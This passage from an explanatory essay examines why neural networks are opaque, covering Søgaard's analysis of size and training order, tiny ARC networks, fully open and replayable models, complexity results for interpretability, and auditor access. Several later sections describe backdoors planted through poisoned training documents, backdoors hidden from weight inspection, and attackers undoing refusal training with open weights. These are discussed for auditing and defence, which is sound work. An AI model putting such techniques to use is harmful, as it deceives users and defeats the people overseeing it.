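| Humphreys | Knowledge of all the relevant elements | Access, if the elements are few enough to learn; neither, if the opacity is essential |
| Boge and Grünke, fundamental opacity | Knowledge that no agent could have in full | Neither |
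| Durán and Formanek | Access to every step and the ability to check them all | Neither, because the steps are too many to check |
| Burrell | Information that others withhold; technical skill; a fit between the mathematics and human reasoning | Disclosure for secrecy; neither for the other two |
| Creel | Knowledge of the algorithm, of how the code realises it, or of the particular run | Access for the run, if it includes the hardware and data, and for simple code; neither for the learned algorithm |
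| Zednik and Greif | An answer to a particular person's question | Disclosure or access for some people and questions; neither for others |
| Beisbart | Knowledge and understanding of why outcomes arise | Neither, though access may help |
| Facchini and Termine | A grasp of the system's elements; information about the phenomenon; a usable format | Disclosure or access where secrecy is the only obstacle; neither for link or semantic opacity |
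| Müller | The bank's reasons (shallow); reasons that even analysts lack (standard); knowledge of what data may reveal (deep) | Disclosure for shallow opacity; neither for standard or deep |
| Demichelis | A rule for applying words, which does not exist | Neither |

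## Which features of a neural network make it opaque?

The bank's engineer could try to make the network less opaque, for example by allowing each weight only two possible values, replacing nonlinear units with linear ones, or deleting most of the weights. Each change removes one feature of the network, and it helps only if that feature makes the network opaque. If the network is opaque because it has so many weights, a billion two-valued weights will be no easier to follow than a billion ordinary ones.

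Researchers often blame several features at once. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" in explainable AI, on which opacity is a by-product of a system's inner complexity and of its "sub-symbolic" nature, meaning that it calculates with numbers that do not individually stand for anything. Someone who holds this view still has to work out which of the two to remove. Søgaard examines five suspected causes one at a time:

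- size, the number of weights
- continuous values, as opposed to yes-or-no ones
- nonlinearity (in a linear model, each input adds a fixed amount to a total, whatever the other inputs are)
- "instrumentality", the use of hidden units, those in the middle layers, that have no set meaning
- "incrementality", training on small batches of data, one after another

### Opacity of inference and opacity of training

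Søgaard also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced its weights. A doctor can likewise justify a cancer diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by noting that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

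A network's inference can be opaque even when there is no training to explain. Training usually starts from random weights, so a network could, by an enormous coincidence, start with exactly the weights that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be equally hard to follow when they score an application, but only one would have a training history to explain. Søgaard concludes that the way a network was trained has no bearing on its inference-opacity.

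### Adding one feature at a time

To find what makes a network opaque, Søgaard takes a small model that everyone finds transparent, adds one feature, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that feature is enough to cause opacity. He adds features rather than removing them because opacity may have two causes, and removing one would leave the other. He compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would not be enough to make the book easy.

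One of his transparent models is a decision tree that sorts coloured blocks. If a block is red, the tree returns 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the tree returns 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box. The tree is easy to follow, but it is not linear, because being a cylinder counts in favour of a 1 for red blocks and against it for blue ones. No single perceptron could compute the same function. With a weight of *a* for red, a weight of *b* for cylinder and a threshold of *t*, it would need *a* + *b* > *t* for the red cylinder, 0 > *t* for the blue box, *a* ≤ *t* for the red box and *b* ≤ *t* for the blue cylinder. The last two conditions give *a* + *b* ≤ 2*t*. Since *t* is negative, 2*t* is smaller than *t*, which contradicts the first condition. The tree is therefore nonlinear and transparent, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity.

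His other transparent model is a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each trait occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities. Suppose the two classes are equally common, boxes make up 90% of class 1 and half of class 0, and all the other objects are cylinders. The probability that a box belongs to class 1 is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), about 64%, and for a cylinder it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), about 17%. The model uses continuous values, yet a person can check its calculations by hand, so continuous values are not enough to cause opacity either.

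A critic might answer that one nonlinear step is easy to follow but a chain of them is not. Søgaard replies with a function of two steps:

- *f*(*x*) = 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30, and otherwise *x*
- *g*(*x*) = 4*f*(*x*) + 3 if *f*(*x*) is above 15, and otherwise *x*

The whole function reduces to three short rules. Up to 15, neither condition applies and the result is *x*, so 10 gives 10. Between 15 and 30, only the second applies and the result is 4*x* + 3, so 20 gives 83. Above 30, both apply and the result is 4(3*x* + 4) + 3 = 12*x* + 19, so 40 gives 499. Søgaard presents the function as a chain of ReLUs, the most common nonlinear units in modern networks, which output zero below a threshold and rise at a fixed rate above it. Unlike a chain of real ReLUs, his function jumps at 15 and 30, but this doesn't affect the argument. He grants that longer chains are harder to trace, but attributes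 this to their length, which is a matter of size.

He treats hidden units in the same way. Physicists multiply volume by density to get mass, and a small decision tree that used mass as a variable would not be opaque. But mass has a name and a place in a theory, and the complaint about hidden units is that they have neither. Clustering is a better example. A clustering program might divide customers into four groups that correspond to nothing anyone had thought of, but people can still see how it assigns a customer to a group.

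Size is the only one of the five features that passes the test for inference-opacity. Søgaard imagines a Naive Bayes model that judges film reviews. It may find four positive words and two negative ones in a 50-word review, and eight positive and four negative in a 100-word review. People can explain these verdicts by saying that some words outweigh others. As the reviews get longer, the words that matter become too many to hold in mind. A decision tree with a million nested conditions would also be too large for a reader to follow. The large models are not opaque in their training, however, because each number in a Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

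| Feature | Test case | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Naive Bayes with a million weights | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | Small Naive Bayes model | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Small decision tree | No | No |
| Hidden units without set meaning | Small tree with a compound variable; clusters | No | No |
| Training in ordered batches | Network with two weights | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

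If Søgaard is right, the engineer gains little by making the network linear or its weights two-valued. Deleting weights is aimed at the right feature but does not go far enough. Some methods can remove 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but a network that had a million weights still has 50,000. (Any summary short enough to grasp will also be less faithful to the network.)

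### Large models that are easy to understand

A large number of weights is not enough to make a model inference-opaque. A perceptron could take a billion yes-or-no inputs, give each a weight of 1, and return 1 if more than half the answers are yes. It would have as many weights as a large neural network, but it would only compute a majority vote, and anyone who knew this could explain any of its outputs and say what would have changed it.

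The film review example has the same weakness. If every positive word counts the same and every negative word counts the same, a count of 8,000 against 4,000 explains the result as well as a count of eight against four. The explanation fails only when the words have many different weights, because then no short statement covers them all.

Søgaard could reply that the relevant size is the length of the shortest adequate description. He points this way in a footnote, accepting that one type of network may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. The psychologist David Marr had a similar idea in 1977. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, recalls that Marr set apart phenomena that arise from many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". On this reading, a network is opaque when nobody can describe what it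 does in much less space than the network itself takes up. This is more plausible than the original claim but harder to apply than counting weights, because failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists.

### Small models that are hard to understand

Søgaard has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and he proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, tests this hypothesis. It is a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The researchers spent most of their effort on networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

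The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters. From its weights alone, the researchers calculated that it should err on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the rate they measured. The network for three numbers has 32 parameters, and they believe they more or less understand it. The network for ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They tried to understand it fully but failed, working out what only 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One of the 5 tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 units are more densely connected.

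ARC's researchers count a network as understood only if they can deduce its accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running examples. Many people would accept a weaker standard. But the 432-parameter network is also opaque by Søgaard's definition, because experts who inspect it cannot yet say why, in general, it answers as it does. Nor can he easily call it large, since he mentions that conventional spam filters and customer risk models had hundreds or thousands of parameters. The task can be described in one sentence, but that description does not explain how the network performs it. The researchers built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to the units in their own design.

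This network differs from a risk model of the same size in how its parameters interact. In a linear model with 432 weights, a missed payment lowers the score by the same amount for everyone. The ARC network applies the same 16 ReLU units ten times, once for each number, and each unit may be on or off each time, so the effect of one number depends on up to 160 on-off states. Nonlinearity doesn't make a small decision tree hard to understand, but it can prevent a long chain of steps from being simplified. Any number of linear steps can be combined into one, but twenty nonlinear steps may not be, because each can double the number of cases to consider, up to about a million.

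Søgaard considers the objection that the five features cause opacity together, even if most are harmless alone. He replies that other learning methods also produce large models, train incrementally and use many variables without set meaning, and that some of these methods, such as random forests that learn from a stream of data, are usually considered transparent. This shows that small models can combine unnamed variables with incremental training and still be easy to follow, but it does not rule out that nonlinearity and depth together make opacity grow much faster than the number of weights. Søgaard grants that depth adds interactions, but holds that for any one type of network, opacity still results from size. ARC's results fit that narrower claim, since the researchers' understanding failed as networks of the same type grew from 10 parameters to 432.

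### Inspecting the parts and grasping the whole

Zerilli attributes opacity to nonlinearity combined with a large number of inputs. Zerilli calls a system "fathomable" if a person can understand the whole of it at once, and "intelligible" if a person can understand it only piece by piece. A long linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, because only the limits of memory and attention prevent a person from understanding it all at once. Zerilli classes deep networks as only "tractable", and neither fathomable nor intelligible, because their operations are exact and computable but do not reveal what the parts contribute to a decision.

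Søgaard has two replies. The first is a counterexample, a small Naive Bayes model with an added rule that outputs "confident" whenever the model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is nonlinear, so the result is unintelligible by Zerilli's criterion, even though it is easy to follow. The second is that programmers can translate neural networks into decision trees. If every network is unintelligible, then so are decision trees, unless the difference is one of size.

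The first reply succeeds, because Zerilli himself counts random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible although they are not linear, so linearity cannot be what makes a system intelligible. The second reply is weaker, because a tree that reproduces a network may be far larger than the network, with a separate branch for each combination of units that can be on or off. Zerilli's better point is that people cannot disentangle the effects of many inputs that interact. If the bank used a linear model with a million weights, the loan officer could not take it all in, but could still tell the applicant exactly what difference her missed payment made. In the network, that difference depends on everything else in her file.

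### What the network has learned

Boge draws a different distinction, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how training changes a network in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned that makes it successful. Boge argues that computer simulations have only the first kind, because scientists must describe what they are simulating before they can write the program. A deep network, however, may succeed by using a pattern that nobody has described.

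In 2014, for example, Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of model to pick out interesting particle collisions in simulated data. Some inputs were basic measurements, such as a particle's momentum across the beam. Others were quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. Shallow networks and boosted decision trees did much worse without the calculated quantities, but the deep network did nearly as well. It had evidently extracted much of the same information from the basic measurements. The physicists could recognise this because they already knew which quantities mattered, but they would not know that when searching for an unknown particle.

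Boge also argues that people can reduce one kind of opacity without the other. Chang and colleagues removed information about one physical quantity at a time from a network's data and checked how its performance changed. For one hypothetical particle, the network could no longer tell signal from background once they had removed information about the mass. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which the particles flew apart before the network failed. They found out what the network relied on without studying how it had learned.

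Søgaard objects to the claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Experts find other kinds of large model inference-opaque too, so what-opacity either differs from inference-opacity or is not unique to deep networks. It does seem to differ, since the molecular biologist's decision tree, for example, is easy to read but does not show how the mutations cause the disease. Søgaard deliberately limits his analysis to a model's internal workings, so his result about size does not explain this kind of ignorance. As for uniqueness, the deep network in the physics experiment depended less on human concepts than the other models did, which is a difference of degree.

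Humphreys, whose definition of opacity began the debate, later described a "representational opacity" specific to networks. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains that Humphreys considers a network's representations implicit, in that people have to work out what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also distributed, in that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, each variable stands for one thing. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as a variable, whereas a network that builds its own variables from the scans may produce ones that mean nothing to a psychiatrist.

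A small example suggests that distribution alone does little to make a network opaque. Suppose one unit holds the sum of two quantities and another holds their difference. Each unit represents both quantities, but if the units read 8 and 2, anyone who knows the arrangement can work out that the quantities are 5 and 3. This supports Søgaard's view that such codes become hard to read only when they involve many variables. Implicitness is harder to dismiss as a source of opacity, because people may decode a quantity exactly and still have no concept that fits it. Humphreys thought that networks might represent aspects of the world that humans cannot interpret. Ratti replies that this matters only for some purposes. It hinders biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops, but not those who want to sort tumours into types, because they can check the sorting against clinical and laboratory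 measurements.

### Why training is opaque

The toy loan unit, which has weights 2, −3 and 1 and approves totals above 1, shows how the order of training cases can matter. Suppose its records cover two past borrowers. Ana is the borrower the unit wrongly refused, who had a job, a missed payment and a home. Ben had only a home, and defaulted. The correction for a wrong refusal adds 1 to the weight of each fact that was present, and the correction for a wrong approval subtracts 1.

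If Ana comes first, the weights become 3, −2 and 2, as before. Ben then scores 2 and the unit wrongly approves him, so the weights change to 3, −2 and 1. If Ben comes first, he scores 1 and the unit correctly refuses him, so nothing changes until Ana's correction makes the weights 3, −2 and 2. The same two records have produced different weights, and only the unit that saw Ana first would refuse another applicant like Ben. A second pass through the records would remove the difference here. When no set of weights fits all the cases, as is common with real borrowers, the order can keep affecting the result.

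Søgaard holds that even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody has recorded the order of its training data, because the order affects the result. ID5R, a method for building decision trees, learns from one case at a time but builds the same tree whatever the order of the cases, so its training is not opaque in this way.

Size makes a neural network's training hard to follow, even with a complete record. Søgaard estimates that a summary of how a network with *n* weights trains on *m* batches would have to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions. For a million weights and a million batches, that is 10¹⁸.

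Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why researchers who have the algorithm, the data, the code and every setting still do not understand how training unfolds, for instance why one run reaches good weights and another does not. They call this lack of understanding "learning opacity". It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the weights. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

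One feature that makes a neural network opaque is its sensitivity to the starting point. Biologists model the size of a population with the rule that each generation's value is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the previous value. Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.530, but starting from 0.52 it is about 0.996. In networks, the method for drawing the random starting weights matters most. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network failed to learn with one method and succeeded with another, although the two differed only in one parameter of the same bell-shaped distribution. Stein and Raidl count this as a small change with a large effect, but admit that this depends on what one calls small.

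Another source of opacity is feedback during training. Training changes each weight by an amount that depends on all the current weights, so each change alters the next correction to every other weight. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why nobody has a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to generalise from experiments instead, with the usual risks of bias and of results that others cannot reproduce.

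The last feature that makes a neural network opaque is its sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that no one could see the difference, and the retrained network gave a different answer on 16 of 30 test images. An engineer could not have predicted this by looking through the training set.

These findings make it less likely that ordered batches are the whole cause. If the bank trained its network on all its records at once, there would be no order to lose, but the result would still depend on the starting weights, and each weight would still affect the others. Søgaard concedes something similar in a footnote, where he attributes the training-opacity of a common clustering method to its random starting point.

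Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation and that some of it may be irreducible. The first claim is doubtful, because they mostly show that researchers cannot foresee the outcome of training without running it, which Laplace's demon could do with its unlimited powers of calculation. The second depends on how much detail one wants. In their example of predators and prey, nobody can calculate the fate of each animal, yet simple equations describe how the two populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl think a similarly coarse description of training may be a promising route. It would let engineers predict whether a run will succeed, but it would not explain why a particular weight has its value.

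## Does full access to a model give understanding of it?

The third step of the argument for transparency is that anyone who has the information about a system understands it. Neural networks allow a direct test, because some developers publish everything that went into a model. If this step is correct, someone with a complete copy should be able to say what the model does and why.

### A network of eight numbers

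Consider a network small enough to print. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and has two hidden units:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can run them all.

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

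The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, but that description appears nowhere in the network. A file of its parameters would hold the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1 and −2. To find the rule, the reader has to calculate the output for each pair of inputs and recognise the pattern in the outputs. Someone who had never thought of "exactly one of the two" as a category could calculate every output correctly and still miss the pattern.

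With a little more work, the reader can also see how the network does this. The first unit counts the 1s. The second switches on only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting its output twice then cancels the count. A reader who understands this can answer what-if questions. For instance, if the −2 were −1, the output for two 1s would be 1, and the network would detect "at least one of the two".

Other weights give the same four answers. The network max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*) measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting them. The two networks differ only on inputs that nobody planned for. When both inputs are 0.5, for example, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. So the four answers alone do not show which calculation produced them.

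This kind of reading soon becomes impractical in larger networks. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years. The order of the weights is also arbitrary, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the file but not the function. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orders. An engineer can also double every number going into one of these units and halve the number coming out without changing any output. A single weight therefore means little until the reader knows how it combines with the others.

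### What fully open models provide

The companies behind the best-known language models, such as GPT and Claude, do not publish the weights. Others, including Meta with Llama 4, publish the weights but not the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training procedure. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review from ETH Zurich, lists more than a dozen, among them OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and Apertus from Switzerland. Even these have gaps. Some developers hold back part of the data, and others publish only a list of web addresses whose contents may change. Other language models, often less open ones, also wrote some of the training text.

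Full openness still allows checks that are impossible with a closed model. Anyone can search the training data for questions from a standard test to find out whether a high score might come from training on the answers. People who run a model on their own computers also know it is the one they tested, whereas a company that serves a closed model could replace it without telling them.

Connecting the data to the weights is much harder. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, point out that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data. Researchers need both the parameters and the sources to investigate where in a model a piece of knowledge ended up. Even with both, the amount of data is daunting. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading it at one token per second would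 take about 475,000 years.

### A training run that outsiders can check

Publishing weights and data together does not prove that the data produced the weights. With ordinary software, a user can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result bit by bit with the published version. But retraining a network will almost certainly produce different weights, even with the same data and code.

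One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different machines combine the parts in different orders. Each small discrepancy then affects every later correction to the weights.

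In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that avoids this problem. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes software that adds numbers in the same order and generates the same random numbers on every supported machine. It also feeds in the training text in one fixed sequence, however many processors share the work. The company published the text, the code, a copy of the model from every hundredth training step, and a digital fingerprint of every step. An outsider can replay any of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. An ordinary computer could not replay the whole run, so the scheme relies on many volunteers who each certify a few steps.

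If volunteers check every step, they establish that the weights came only from the declared data and procedure. This would expose a developer who had secretly added documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A few documents can be enough to plant one, so a developer could cheat even if only a few steps went unchecked.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the comparable OLMo 2 model received. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2.

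An auditor of Open-1B can know which documents the model saw and in what order, but to identify its biases from them, the auditor would have to know how training on 400 billion tokens changed its 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the audit makes an auditor certain "which biases may be present" in the model. Open-1B removes one source of training-opacity that Søgaard identified, the unrecorded order of the data. But by his estimate, a summary of this training run would have to cover at least 2 × 10²³ interactions.

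Even the developers learned about their network mainly from experiments. In an early version, the corrections in one part of the network began to grow out of control after about 2,000 training steps. The team could inspect every number, but they found the cause by replacing suspected components one at a time. The problem stopped when they replaced the layers that stored weights in a compressed 8-bit form.

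### What openness costs

Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of fully open models generally cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Open-1B is an exception. Developers have demonstrated exact replay of training only for models with about a billion parameters, and it is not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. Another method runs the training inside secure hardware that signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights. Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far the method works only for small models and for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further.

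Confirming where the weights came from would not rule out a backdoor, because poisoned documents might be in the published data, which is too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. If someone did find them, the developer could say that a stranger had put them on the web.

Openness also helps attackers. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks designed using a model's weights can work better than attacks designed without them, and that some also succeed against other models. Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Attackers can learn from published data which languages the safety training covers least, and they can use a published data filter to write poisoned documents that will pass it. Software companies can usually fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but language models have no equally simple and reliable fix. Once people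 have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

Researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses from experiments on open-weight models, and developers of closed models have used the results. Zingg and colleagues do not recommend any one level of openness for everyone. Most of the dangers they describe come from giving everybody access, so those dangers are weaker reasons for refusing access to a few auditors.

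### A fully known microprocessor

Trained networks are an imperfect test of whether complete information brings understanding, because nobody knows the correct account of how they work and so nobody can tell how close an explanation comes to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead chose a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 family of chips, used in the Apple I and the Atari video game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games.

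Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain. For its behaviours, they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and ran only the start-up of each. They could record every transistor and wire, far more than anyone can record from a living brain, and they analysed the recordings with the usual methods of neuroscience.

They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors help with simple operations such as addition, which only some of the games used at that point, but a researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that it had transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

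Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none had a direct connection with brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

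Engineering students learn a much better account of how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

In the experiment, complete data and the standard methods of the time did not produce an understanding of the chip, although one was certainly available. This does not show that complete access is useless. Jonas and Kording call the wiring diagram a crucial first step, because the simulation required it. They also acknowledge that disabling transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

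Engineers understand the chip because its designers built it in levels and named the parts. Nobody designed a trained network that way. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that it is often unclear whether to attribute a network's behaviour to single units, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. The engineer at the bank therefore has a complete wiring diagram but no hierarchy of named parts to look for.

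This difference also limits what we can learn about networks from the chip. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who test their methods on hand-picked, easily understood data may develop methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Networks might work in many ways that nobody has thought of. By the paper's standard, a method is good if further experiments confirm the understanding it produces.

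### Can anyone summarise a trained network?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to grasp. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody the researchers know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

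Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known short set of rules for playing well. Any small set leaves out a great deal, which is why centuries of instruction books have not fully explained how to play it well. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go. A person knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies such facts. A network that performs as well as a person must store an enormous number of them, so a short description could not perform equally well. They report that engineers had been unable to shrink networks for classifying photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, much below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even these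 smaller versions.

The argument works only against summaries that could replace the network, and understanding usually requires less. A person can understand how a dictionary is organised, and answer what-if questions about it, without memorising the definitions. If a network looked up all its facts in the same simple way, people could understand the method however many facts there were. Lillicrap and Kording accept that rough descriptions of parts of the brain may be useful for prediction, but doubt that any will summarise how it performs complex tasks as well as temperature and pressure summarise a gas. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

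The mass of facts a model contains about the world can't be the only obstacle to understanding it. The Alignment Research Center's 432-parameter network for finding the second largest number contains no such facts, yet the researchers could not fully explain it.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend focusing on how networks learn, which they think people can understand. That may be good advice for neuroscientists, but it doesn't help the refused loan applicant. The bank could use the same training code to produce a network that ignores her district or one that penalises it, depending on the data, so the code would not show which kind scored her application.

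They leave open whether anyone will find a language that describes trained networks compactly. They suggest that, if this is impossible, researchers should look for a proof. So far, computer scientists have proved only a more limited result.

### Questions that take too long to answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how hard it is for a computer with every weight available to answer questions about a model's decisions. They considered models whose inputs are all yes or no. Applied to a refused loan, their main questions are these:

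- What is the smallest number of entries that would have to change for the bank to approve the loan?
- What is the smallest set of entries that guarantees the refusal, whatever the other entries are?
- Of all possible applications that share certain entries, how many would the bank approve?

All three are easy for the toy loan unit, which gives 2 for a job, −3 for a missed payment and 1 for a home, and approves scores above 1. The unit refuses the applicant with a job, a missed payment and a home, but would approve the same applicant without the missed payment. A missed payment guarantees refusal by itself, because even a homeowner with a job then scores only 0. Of the four possible applicants without a missed payment, the unit approves the two who have jobs.

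In any single-unit model like this, each entry adds a fixed amount to the score, so a computer can find the smallest change by ranking the entries by how much changing each would help and changing them in that order. This method fails for the eight-number network, where the effects of single changes do not add up. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0. Changing either input alone makes the output 1, but changing both leaves it at 0.

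The table gives the general results. "Fast" means that the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the model.

| Question | Single unit | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these entries guarantee the result? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
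| How many applications pass? | Hard to count exactly (#P-complete), fast to approximate | Fast | Hard (#P-complete), even to approximate |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, and the results in the table depend on assumptions of this kind.

This difficulty arises in networks because they can compute logical formulas. In the eight-number network, the unit *h*₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as an "and". The unit max(0, 1 − *x*) acts as a "not". A programmer can combine such units to build a network that computes any formula of yes-or-no logic. Counting the inputs that this network accepts means counting the formula's solutions, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

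These worst-case results show that some networks defeat every fast method, but the bank's network may not be one of them. The size of the question also matters. If an application has forty entries, there are 10,700 ways to change up to three of them, and a computer can score them all in moments without examining the weights. To confirm by trial that two particular entries guarantee a refusal, it would have to try every combination of the other 38, about 275 billion. The applicant can therefore find out fairly easily what she could change, but establishing what made the refusal certain is much harder. For a language model reading a thousand words, even the search for a small change can become too large. Barceló and colleagues do not define interpretability by computing time, and they recognise that it also depends on people.

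Similar difficulties arise when researchers look for a circuit, a part of a network that produces a certain behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Work in this area has proved that basic versions of the search can take infeasibly long, even for an approximate answer.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a small example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to show that the result depends on what counts as a smallest circuit. Their network has inputs *x* and *y* and six parts. One part passes on *y*, two pass on *x*, two output 1 when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, and one always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. The duplicate parts cancel, so the network's output always equals *y*.

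An engineer who removes one part at a time would drop only the part that always gives 0 and stop with five, because removing any one of the others changes the output. Removing both *x* parts together, however, would not change it. Another engineer might end up with one *x* part and one "exactly one" part, which together also give *y*. Removing either would change the output, so this engineer might conclude that the network has to compare its inputs, even though the single part that passes on *y* would have been enough.

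Hadad and colleagues also show that finding a circuit takes fewer tests under weaker standards. If the circuit needs only one indispensable part, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the network's size. If every part must be indispensable, their method may need a number that grows with the square of the size. For a network with a thousand parts, that means about ten tests in the first case and about a million in the second. Their software can also prove that a circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments on image-recognition networks, circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the image. Researchers can therefore obtain useful guarantees even when they can't find the best possible answer.

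Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some backdoors (deliberately hidden behaviours) that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

### Why auditors still need access

Access may be necessary for understanding even though it is not sufficient. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need it. Auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers have to guess which questions will reveal a problem. With the weights, they can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model misbehave, study its internal activity, and fine-tune it to see whether it has dangerous abilities it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide what to test.

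An auditor without the weights can miss a small change to the eight-number network. Suppose someone adds a third unit, *h*₃ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 2), and adds 5*h*₃ to the output. For inputs of 0 and 1 the new unit is always 0, so an auditor who tests all four normal cases will find nothing wrong. An auditor with the weights will see the extra unit and can work out that it affects the output only when the inputs add up to more than 2. If both inputs are 2, the output is 8 instead of −2.

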